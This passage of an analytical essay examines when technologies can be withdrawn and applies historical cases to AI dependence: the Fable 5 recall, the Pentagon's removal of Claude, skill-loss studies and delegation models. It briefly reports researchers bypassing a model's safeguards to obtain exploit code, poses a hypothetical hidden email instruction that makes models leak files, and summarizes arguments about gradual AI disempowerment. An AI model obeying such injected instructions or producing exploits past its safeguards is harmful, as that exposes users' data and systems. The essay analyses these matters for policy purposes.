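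Measuring SVB by its customers' own dependence wouldn't rescue the rule. Some lenders depended just as heavily on LIBOR, and it ended anyway.

### A fixed replacement time

A limit based on replacement time doesn't explain these decisions any better. If officials refused to withdraw any technology that would take more than, say, two years to replace, the FCA would have kept LIBOR and Congress would have left Huawei's equipment in place. Even a limit of a few weeks wouldn't explain why TikTok stayed, since most of its viewers could have moved to another app within days.

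LIBOR also shows that replacement time depends on when someone measures it. In July 2017, the industry needed years to move its contracts, so an overnight ban would have been disastrous. By the end, it needed almost no time because the new rates were already in use.

An official can therefore still order the withdrawal of a technology that takes a long time to replace by setting a distant date, provided that the harm is tolerable until then. This doesn't work for a bank run, or for any technology that is doing serious damage now. LIBOR and Huawei contradict the rule, so the IRS master file and IPv4 can't confirm it, even though both have long replacement times and remain in use.

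### Replacement time against tolerable interruption

The remaining rule is that officials will refuse to withdraw a technology if replacing it would take longer than people can manage without it, and no adequate fallback can cover the difference.

This fits seven of the nine cases in which someone on the user's side made the decision. (Russia made the decision about German gas, so that case can't show what German officials would have ordered.) IPv4 and the IRS master file remain in use because nothing could replace them in time. SVB's depositors couldn't wait for their money. The ARPANET, Japan and LIBOR cases all had working fallbacks. Rural phone companies had orders to remove Huawei's equipment, but they kept much of it running until they could pay for replacements.

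Lehman Brothers is an exception to the rule. It had no buyer, and replacing its business in an orderly way would have taken much longer than the markets could wait, yet officials let it fail. They said afterwards that they had no legal power to lend to it. The rule correctly predicted the damage from a sudden failure but not the officials' decision to allow one. People can order or allow a withdrawal that does far more damage than they expect.

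TikTok is a counterexample in the other direction. Its users had good substitutes and could have waited, so under the rule it could have been withdrawn, but the president saw a political advantage in keeping the app. A good fallback makes withdrawal easier to bear, but it happens only if somebody wants it.

Comparing two times is the best of the three rules, but it's also the easiest to manipulate. Once a withdrawal has succeeded or been refused, anyone can call the fallback adequate or inadequate to match the outcome. In March 2022, forecasts of Germany's losses without Russian gas ranged from 0.5% to 12% of GDP because experts disagreed about the fallback. The result of applying the rule that month would have depended on which forecast was used.

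Testing the fallback first avoids this. Japan did so almost by accident. The earthquake stopped some reactors at once, but most of the others ran until their next inspections, which were spread over the following 14 months. Each later closure showed whether the remaining plants could meet demand before the next one followed. SVB's regulators had one weekend and no chance to try an ordinary failure on a few depositors first.

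### How far ten cases can go

Ten cases are too few to test a three-part rule, particularly when the people making the estimates know how each case ended. Someone who knows that the ARPANET's switch succeeded, for example, may be tempted to say that its users could tolerate a few weeks of trouble. If they could tolerate only hours, the rule's result for this case would depend entirely on whether temporary exemptions count as a fallback.

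The choice of cases also makes lock-in look more common than it is. Suppose people rely heavily on 50 technologies, and officials could remove 40 of them. If historians write about all 10 that officials could not remove but only 2 of the 40 that they could, then 10 of the 12 recorded technologies, or 83%, were impossible to remove, compared with 20% of the full set. Maas describes a similar distortion in the history of weapons, where abandoned weapons end up as obscure footnotes.

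Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because authorities prefer to order withdrawals that look safe. Rinscheid et al. (2021) point out that phase-out policies tend to focus on replacing one component, such as a substance or a technology. Removing one ingredient from a product does little to show whether society could do without the product itself.

The same percentage can mean different things in different cases. For IPv4 it is the share of people who would lose most of the internet, for the ARPANET it is the share of computers, and for SVB it is the share of assets in dollars. A country that loses 30% of its electricity can turn off some lights, but a bank customer who loses access to 30% of a payroll account may be unable to pay about a third of the staff.

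The hardest problem is distinguishing unwillingness from inability. The German government was unwilling to give up Russian gas, but the country managed without it once Russia cut the supply. At Credit Suisse, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but preferred a sale.

SVB is harder to classify. Kupiec (2023) told the US Senate banking committee that legislation places no checks and balances on the power to declare a systemic risk exception. If he is right, the declaration shows only that the officials involved agreed to make it. They may have prevented a disaster, or protected wealthy depositors from losses the economy could have absorbed. In a later Federal Reserve speech, Barr called the speed and severity of the run unprecedented. That makes the officials' fear understandable, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the guarantee.

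### Whether any number survives

No percentage of dependence or number of years separates the technologies people withdrew from those they kept. The threshold for coal pledges is a statistical estimate, but it applies to one technology, varies with the quality of government and changed substantially in four years. The fastest decline of a fossil fuel in any large country was Britain's, at 30% in a decade, but Japan gave up nuclear power nearly nine times as fast.

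What can be calculated is how long a fallback must last in a particular case:

time the fallback must cover = replacement time − tolerable interruption

If a hospital can manage without a system for 3 days and needs 30 to replace it, its fallback must carry the essential work for 27 days. If the fallback can last only 10, the hospital will be 17 days short, and its managers will probably refuse to switch the system off unless leaving it on is even more dangerous. The 27 days are specific to that hospital. That number would fall to zero if the hospital could install the replacement before removing the old system, and rise if it dismissed the staff who know how to work without it.

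## What happened when AI was taken away

Governments and developers have taken individual AI systems away from people who were using them, but never AI as a whole. In 2026 the US government forced two withdrawals of Claude, the family of models made by the American company Anthropic. One removed a model within hours, three days after its release. In the other, the Pentagon had six months to stop using software it had relied on since 2024. The table compares these withdrawals with two earlier cases.

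| Withdrawal | Time in use beforehand | Notice | What users could turn to | Time out of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 months | Almost none | Other AI tools, or ways around the block | About 4 weeks |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | None | GPT-5 | Days, for paying users |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Since 2024 | 6 months | ChatGPT, Grok and other models | Still out of use |
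| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Older Claude models and rivals | 19 days |

### A model recalled after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for finding and fixing software flaws. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a government letter directing it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for all customers and keep its other models running. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

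American customers lost access even though the directive didn't cover them, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A government that wants to withdraw a system from some users may therefore have to withdraw it from everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the recall prevented little harm, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The existence of similar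 models also made the recall less disruptive for customers, who could switch to them.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls 18 days after Fable 5 disappeared, and customers got it back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. By its own figures, the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government had approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Other partners were still waiting for it at the end of the month. They lost more than Fable 5 customers did if, as Anthropic believes, Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities.

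The episode shows that a government can take a leading model off the market in one evening, but it is poor evidence of how much people depended on the model. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though few of them can have reorganised their work around it in three days, and they could return to whatever they had used the week before. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published an estimate of what customers lost.

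### The Pentagon's 220 days

The Pentagon had used Claude for longer and for more important work. It wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In the week before the break, Fortune (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who expected Claude to be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

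On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months. *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland) reports that Anthropic was to hand its services over to another provider during this period. Hegseth therefore planned from the start for the military to change suppliers, not to work without AI.

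The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. A week into the war, Fortune reported that the military was still using Claude to help identify potential targets. At that point Anthropic was the only company with AI models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

The memo in that headline, dated 6 March, came from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer. She gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and gave contractors the same deadline to stop using them on Pentagon work. She would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". Anyone who wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing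 the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

The exemption clause comes close to making a rollback threshold part of an order. Davies warned in the same memo of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", but she was willing to keep Claude for any essential task that had no fallback. The number of exemptions she granted would directly measure how much of the Pentagon's use was past the threshold, but the department doesn't appear to have published it.

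#### Resistance and delay

Some of the people who had to carry out the order expected it to take much longer than six months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. This was only his estimate, and another contractor said only that recertification could take months. According to the same report, carried by Military Times, some staff had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, a tool for writing software, and others stood to lose the automated agents they had built to sift data. Palantir, which runs the Pentagon's main intelligence platform, Maven, would have to rebuild parts of its software.

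Some staff delayed on purpose. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Officials also debated whether to commit fully to a new supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Dixit's model of exit predicts this behaviour, because the dispute could still have ended.

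Replacements arrived sooner than Saunders's estimate suggested. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho), the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

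On 5 October, 220 days after the order, a spokesperson told MeriTalk and the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". This was 39 days after Hegseth's six months ended and 33 days after Davies's 180 days ended.

#### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude in the last week of September or the first days of October, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Several also said Claude was part of Maven, where analysts used it to turn satellite images and drone footage into possible targets and briefings.

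Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Michael was defending a policy in public, while the BBC spoke to former officials and contractors, some of whom may have opposed it. The two sides may also have been describing different things, since Palantir could have installed new models in Maven months earlier while some units kept running older workflows on Claude. One source knew about Maven from a demonstration earlier in the year, which can't show what was in use in September. The BBC's sources are more convincing when they say more generally that Claude remained in use after the deadline, because by Michael's own figure about 10% of the work was still unfinished on 10 September.

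The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude entirely. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Michael was asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it didn't for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which does not rule out office work.

#### A change of supplier

The case shows how long replacement took but not the gap cost, because the military kept using Claude until a replacement was ready. The military needed about seven months to change its AI supplier under orders from the president, during a war that gave it reasons both to hurry and to delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the time taken showed such systems are "not just plug and play". That is fair, but seven months is short compared with the seven years Britain allowed for removing Huawei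 from its 5G networks.

Opinions differ on whether the new models are as good. One contractor told Reuters in the spring that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the military's platform, which lacked agents and access to email, so the comparison mainly reflects the platform rather than the models. The Pentagon has published no measurements that would settle the question.

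The order also survived a long legal fight. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic has challenged the second ruling. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to put contractors who use Claude at risk. For most of the phase-out, then, staff were removing a system without knowing whether the order would stand.

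### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Unlike the Pentagon's users, who had months to prepare, Italians had almost no warning at the end of March 2023, when their data-protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing their data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The ban is now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT was then only four months old, but it let economists compare Italians with similar people in countries where ChatGPT still worked.

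In a 2023 paper, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. If Italian output fell from 100 to 70 while output elsewhere fell from 100 to 90, they would attribute a fall of 20 to the ban. They estimated that Italian output dropped by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, so many programmers may have recovered by evading the ban.

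It is hard to believe that losing a four-month-old chatbot caused a fall of half, particularly as GitHub's own AI assistant was still available. When Kreitmeir and Raschky later expanded the sample to over 36,000 users, they found mixed effects instead. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The beginners' improvement suggests that some of them had been using ChatGPT in ways that didn't help them. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no lasting damage in either version of the study.

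Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues instead compared the stock returns of Italian companies whose work was more or less exposed to generative AI. During the ban, returns were about 9% lower for the more exposed companies. Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, so this figure doesn't measure lost output. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that stricter regulation would follow, since a block that any programmer could evade in minutes is unlikely to have done that much damage by itself.

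### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most people knew as ChatGPT, with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 did better on most tests, and OpenAI expected users to welcome it. Many objected, some because they were attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and others because they had built working habits around it. OpenAI restored the old model to paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI tried again in 2026. In late January it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so despite protests. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Most people had gradually moved to newer models while the old one was available as a fallback.

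The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August stopped nothing essential, since GPT-5 could do nearly everything it did. OpenAI restored it anyway, which shows, like the president's decision on TikTok, that users can get a withdrawal reversed even when they lose little by any practical measure. It also shows that one model may be a substitute for another to a programmer fixing a bug but not to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening.

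### Outages

Outages avoid the selection bias in deliberate withdrawals, because nobody orders them. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell most for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and delayed or skipped trades when it was unavailable.

The finding shows that some people depend on AI from hour to hour, but most outages end the same day. A trader who postpones a purchase until the afternoon loses little, and a firm can wait out a short interruption without testing its fallback. Outage studies therefore can't show what happens when AI is unavailable for weeks.

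Outages can also show that a service and its backup depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. A business that kept accounts with both had prepared for either company to fail, but not for a failure at a supplier they shared.

### Whether people can take the work back

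In nearly all these cases, users replaced one AI system with another. If no AI were available, they would need skills they may have lost.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of examinations that find at least one. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight suspicious spots. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they used AI in some examinations but not others, and found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 they did without it.

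The study followed the centres as they adopted AI, rather than randomly assigning some doctors to use it and others never to use it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. For example, the workload rose to 1,382 examinations in the later period, nearly three-quarters more than before, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may have differed too.

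The later examinations with AI strengthen this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%. AI is supposed to raise detection, so a lower rate with it suggests that the work or the patients had changed. Loss of skill could produce the same pattern if doctors had grown careless and did worse even with AI. The study can't separate these explanations, and its estimate of the fall in detection without AI is imprecise, ranging from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

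Even if skill loss caused the whole fall, the doctors working without AI still found adenomas about four-fifths as often as before. A decline of that size would mean missed growths and probably some avoidable cancers, but hospitals could have gone back to unaided examinations. Nobody tested how quickly the doctors' performance would recover if the AI stayed off.

Experiments in schools have a stronger design, but they measure how well students learn new material, whereas the Polish doctors already had the skill. *The enrichment paradox* cites one by Bastani and colleagues, in which students who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers removed the difference. The 17% is therefore mostly learning that never happened. In the long run, this matters more for withdrawal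 than lost skill does, because a hospital can retrain doctors who once knew how to work unaided, but those trained entirely with AI would be learning for the first time.

Reluctance to work without AI can be mistaken for lost skill. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without, assigned at random. METR reported in February 2026 that when it tried to repeat the experiment, some programmers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its new results probably understated how much AI helps, because the tasks where AI helps most were the most likely to be missing.

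These programmers could almost certainly still write code by hand. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made slow work less attractive. But managers who count on staff as a fallback need people who are willing as well as able to do the work. If good programmers would rather resign than work without AI, a company could lose its fallback before anyone's skills decline.

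### A model of skill loss

*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, tries to calculate when such losses become hard to reverse. Its model tracks two quantities. H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The AI's own capability, K, stays fixed. The first equation gives the change in skill over time:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the first part, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. In the second part, people forget at a rate β, which grows with the share of work they delegate.

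Suppose the learning and forgetting rates are both 0.05 and a worker has a skill of 0.8. If the worker delegates half of all tasks, learning adds 0.004 per period and forgetting takes away 0.02, so skill declines. If the worker delegates a tenth, learning adds 0.007 and forgetting takes away 0.004, so skill improves. Learning and forgetting balance when the worker delegates about 17% of tasks.

The second equation gives the change in delegation:

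change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D_avg

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (the first part, with strength γ) and when others around them delegate (the second part, with strength δ). D_avg is the average share that everyone delegates. Together, the equations produce a vicious circle in which delegation reduces skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads to more delegation.

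The paper simulated 100 people over 200 periods for many values of K. Average skill ended above 0.8 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The paper places its critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. Under other assumptions about the rates, the threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

Regular interruptions help in this model because they force people to practise. With K at 0.90, final skill is 0.13 if the AI never fails and 0.35 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. The 92% gain from keeping a fifth of tasks free of AI is a rise from 0.16 to 0.31. The simulated people began at about 0.8, so they lose most of their skill even with that policy.

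#### Problems with the threshold

The threshold at 0.85 appears only in the simulation, where random variation pushes people into the vicious circle. In the equations alone, a population that starts fully skilled and delegates nothing stays that way at any K below 1. The starting skill of 0.8 may also matter, because an AI begins to outperform the average person at that level. The threshold might have moved if people had started at 0.6 or 0.95.

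The paper estimates the forgetting rate separately for education, colonoscopy, navigation and flying, using a single measurement for each. For colonoscopy, it converts the 21% relative fall over 12 weeks into a rate as follows:

β = −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12 ≈ 0.02 per week

This formula gives a rate for any decline, so the fit isn't evidence for the model. A straight line would pass through the same two points. The paper acknowledges this limitation. The formula also leaves out learning, although the Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. For pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. For navigation, it turns a correlation between satellite-navigation use and poorer spatial memory into a decline of "approximately 30%".

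The paper's main test uses much more data, but none of it is about AI. The test fits the skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so chatbots can hardly have affected these scores. The average across richer countries fell from 500 to 472, and 17 of those 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. The paper notes that scores were already falling before then and that it can't show what caused the decline.

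The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores using three fitted parameters. Two simpler models account for slightly more, at 96.1% and 98.1%, but the paper's reason for preferring its own model is that the others need 16 and 30 parameters. This comparison may be unfair to the simpler models. Three shared parameters could hardly reproduce the large gaps between countries such as Finland and Indonesia unless the calculation began from each country's actual first score. The paper's model therefore probably uses those scores without counting them as parameters, while the totals for the simpler models include such starting points.

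The paper places real AI systems on the scale by dividing their scores on four tests by those of human experts. The tests cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and later models reached 0.96. But one researcher disputes GPT-4's result on the law exam, and the lower figure brings its average down to 0.83, below the threshold. Exam scores are also a poor guide to how much work people will hand over to AI, because a model can pass a medical exam without being able to examine a patient.

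Park, Kim and Han rightly call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies still have to test. Their claim that recovery would take centuries is weaker still, because the paper gives two very different recovery times. The main text gives 77.8 time units when ε is 0.01, while the supplement says that people who start with no skill need about 2,000 to reach 0.5. Solving the first equation with the supplement's values gives about 92. Relearning speeds up as skill returns, and even if it stayed at its slow initial rate, it would take only 1,000 units. If forgetting runs at the same rate of 0.05, a population that delegates everything takes about 88 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01, so recovery in the model can take about as long as the loss did.

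## Whether the historical thresholds apply to AI

The historical cases don't give us a percentage of dependence beyond which nobody would withdraw AI. The rule that fit those cases best compares how long a technology takes to replace with how long people can manage without it. We can apply this rule to AI, but the answer for one supplier's model is very different from the answer for AI as a whole.

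### Changing suppliers

A firm that adopts an AI model has to write instructions for it, connect it to other software and learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. The firm must repeat much of this work with a new model, so AI has switching costs like those of older software. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

Most suppliers' models take in text and return text through similar interfaces, so a programmer may be able to switch a simple application to a rival's model in an afternoon. No bank could replace its COBOL programs that quickly. For routine office work, this difference is a good reason to doubt the comparison with older systems. It is a weaker reason for a hospital or an army, which has to test a new model before relying on it, even if the interfaces are similar.

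Easy switching also depends on rivals having room for new customers. Suppose supplier A handles 40% of all requests to AI models, B and C handle 30% each, and B and C have enough computers to handle a fifth more than they do now. A single firm could easily leave A. But if A shut down, B and C could absorb only 12 of its 40 percentage points, leaving 28% of all requests unanswered until someone installed more computers.

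AI tools could do some of the work of changing suppliers, just as they already help agencies convert old code. They help least when the withdrawal is sudden, because the tools themselves may be withdrawn too. Some Pentagon programmers, for example, lost Claude's coding tool while their department was changing suppliers.

### If an AI company went bankrupt

An AI company's customers can keep using its models after a bankruptcy, the kind of failure people often have in mind when they call such companies "too big to fail." When a bank fails, its customers' money may be stuck or partly gone. An AI model, however, is a set of files that computers run, and it works as well after a bankruptcy as before if somebody pays for the computers and the staff.

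Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year from customers, spends $7 billion running its existing models and spends another $8 billion developing new ones. It loses $5 billion a year and may go bankrupt. A buyer could stop development and earn $3 billion a year from the existing models. If running the models cost $12 billion instead, the buyer would have to raise prices by a fifth, without losing customers, just to break even. The risk that customers lose the models therefore depends on whether they pay enough to cover the running costs, and a regulator could find this out before any crisis.

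Customers of an AI company also have less reason to rush to leave than a bank's depositors, because a customer who cancels a subscription takes nothing from the others. The more immediate danger is that a company that rents its computers loses them when it stops paying. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring plans, like those they require from banks, that settle in advance who would keep the models running and for how long.

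Lenders and shareholders could still lose a lot of money, and a government might rescue the company to protect them. Such a rescue would be weak evidence that the company's customers could not have managed without its models. Customers can also lose a model while its developer stays in business, as when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in one evening.

### Doing without AI altogether

Changing suppliers doesn't help if every supplier's model has the same fault. Suppose researchers discovered that a hidden instruction in an email could make any large language model reveal the confidential files it was handling, and that nobody knew how to prevent it. A firm that switched to another supplier's model would have the same problem, so it would need people or older software to do the work.

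Take an office where AI now does work that once needed 60 staff. If the office can move to another supplier in two weeks, it loses half a month of work from 60 people, or 30 staff-months. If it has to give up AI and can hire 10 people at the end of each month, it loses 60 staff-months in the first month, 50 in the second, and so on:

60 + 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 210 staff-months

If it can hire only 3 people a month, the loss is 630.

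| What the office turns to | Time until all the work resumes | Work lost | Cost at $10,000 per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's model | 2 weeks | 30 staff-months | $300,000 |
| Hiring 10 people a month | 6 months | 210 staff-months | $2.1 million |
| Hiring 3 people a month | 20 months | 630 staff-months | $6.3 million |

If a model's fault would cause $1 million of harm, the manager should switch to a sound rival model if one exists, but should not give up AI. The office relies on AI equally in all three rows, so whether it is past the rollback threshold depends on which fallback the manager considers.

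The slowest row is probably the most realistic for a fault in all AI models, because every office would be hiring at the same time, like the states that needed COBOL programmers in 2020. The table also assumes new staff are fully productive on their first day. If each needed three months of training, both hiring rows would rise by 180 staff-months.

When hiring is the bottleneck, the loss grows much faster than dependence. An office that had handed over the work of 120 people and could hire 10 a month would lose 780 staff-months, nearly four times as much as the office that had handed over the work of 60. The simple gap-cost formula doesn't capture this because it treats replacement time as fixed, whereas here it increases with the number of people the office has to hire. For the same reason, keeping some staff greatly reduces the loss. If the 60-person office had kept 20 of those people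 doing the work by hand, its loss at 3 hires a month would fall from 630 staff-months to 287.

Most AI use is recent, so many of the people who used to do the work are still available. This is the best reason to think that AI has not yet passed the threshold in most offices. That reason will weaken with time unless people keep practising the work.

AI could also help to build its own replacement. Before a planned withdrawal, an office could use AI to write an ordinary program that sorts invoices by fixed rules, then run the program without AI. This is an advantage over older technologies such as COBOL systems, which can't write their successors. But the office needs notice, and the method works only for tasks that an ordinary program can do, which excludes tasks such as answering an unusual customer complaint, for which nobody has written fixed rules.

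### When people stop checking

An office manager can at least see how many staff have gone. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a loss that is harder to see, in which people keep their jobs but stop checking what AI systems produce. The paper changes Arthur's model of competing technologies. Hila keeps the benefit of choosing what others choose but lets the quality of the work change as well:

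payoff from delegating = P(n) / C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, meaning they accept AI output with little or no checking. P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort each person spends, and r is the gain from doing as others do. Quality falls as n rises because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output.

Suppose 100 people each choose between checking and delegating. Work that a person checks has a quality of 90 and takes 10 units of effort, which gives a payoff of 9. Delegated work takes only 5 units of effort. Its quality would be 80 if hardly anyone delegated, but it falls by 0.4 for each person who does. Everyone also gains 0.05 for each person who works the same way. (Hila gives a formula only for delegating, so this example assumes a matching one for checking.)

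| What people do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 14 each |
| One person delegates while the rest check | about 16 for that person |
| Everyone delegates | 13 each |
| One person checks while the rest delegate | about 9 for that person |

The example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gains by delegating, whatever the others do, so everyone delegates and gets 13, although each would have got 14 if everyone had kept checking. Hila suggests that institutions could change the payoffs with audits, penalties and disclosure rules. As with Arthur's subsidies, a smaller intervention is enough if it comes early. In the example, a penalty of just over 2 would keep people checking if everyone still did, but it would take more than 4 to bring them back once everyone had stopped.

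The result depends on how far quality falls. If it fell to 50 instead of 40 when everyone delegated, each person would get 15, which is better than checking, and there would be no dilemma. The model also leaves out improvement in the AI itself, which could raise quality while more people delegate. In Hila's printed formula, quality falls from the first user onwards, but in the text, it can rise at first and fall only past some critical number of users. The paper has no data on what that number might be.

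Hila also considers a less gloomy outcome, in which a lasting minority keeps checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand the work. They would be a fallback if AI had to be withdrawn, but an employer who judged everyone by speed alone would probably lose them.

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that AI lock-in is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations. They use "lock-in" to mean reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves them exposed when AI becomes unavailable or compromised, which is closer to a loss of fallback than to the economists' idea of a high switching cost. They expect service disruptions or conflicts between countries to make the danger much worse. Their argument relies on detailed scenarios, which can show how a failure might unfold but not how much of today's AI use already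 involves this kind of reliance.

### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) propose a more drastic version of this argument, called gradual disempowerment. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), people would slowly lose influence as AI systems became more capable than human experts. AI would replace workers first and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material would change the culture, and a state that governed through AI would have less need for its citizens to take part. No sudden takeover would be necessary, and the process would be effectively irreversible. The people who might want to withdraw AI would then no longer have the power to do so.

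Jedlička objects that the account contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a trend can reverse or split. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decline to walk through. He also thinks the prospect of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

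The history of withdrawals partly supports him. Japan's authorities kept reactors closed after Fukushima even though the country had relied on them for decades. But Japan also had spare power stations, and opposition to a technology doesn't provide a substitute for it. Public feeling can also make withdrawal harder. Jedlička lists attachment among the forces that scenarios neglect, and users' attachment to GPT-4o helped bring it back in 2025.

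Jedlička's best point is that beliefs about a technology can be self-fulfilling, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail. If managers believe that nobody will ever withdraw AI, they have no reason to pay for a fallback, and without one, AI soon can't be withdrawn. The opposite happened with LIBOR. Once the regulator made clear that it would stop supporting the rate, the industry spent four years preparing to do without it.

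Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating work to AI is not a permanent loss of control as long as people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An organisation can check whether it still has these. This distinction helps to judge the disempowerment argument, because a general trend towards more delegation doesn't show that organisations have lost them.

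### Features with little precedent

AI has spread faster than most of the older technologies. Banks built up their COBOL systems over decades, whereas the Pentagon had used Claude for only about two years when it ordered commanders to remove it from systems that included missile defence. Fast adoption leaves less time to discover harms before people come to rely on a technology. But it also means that people still remember the old way of working well.

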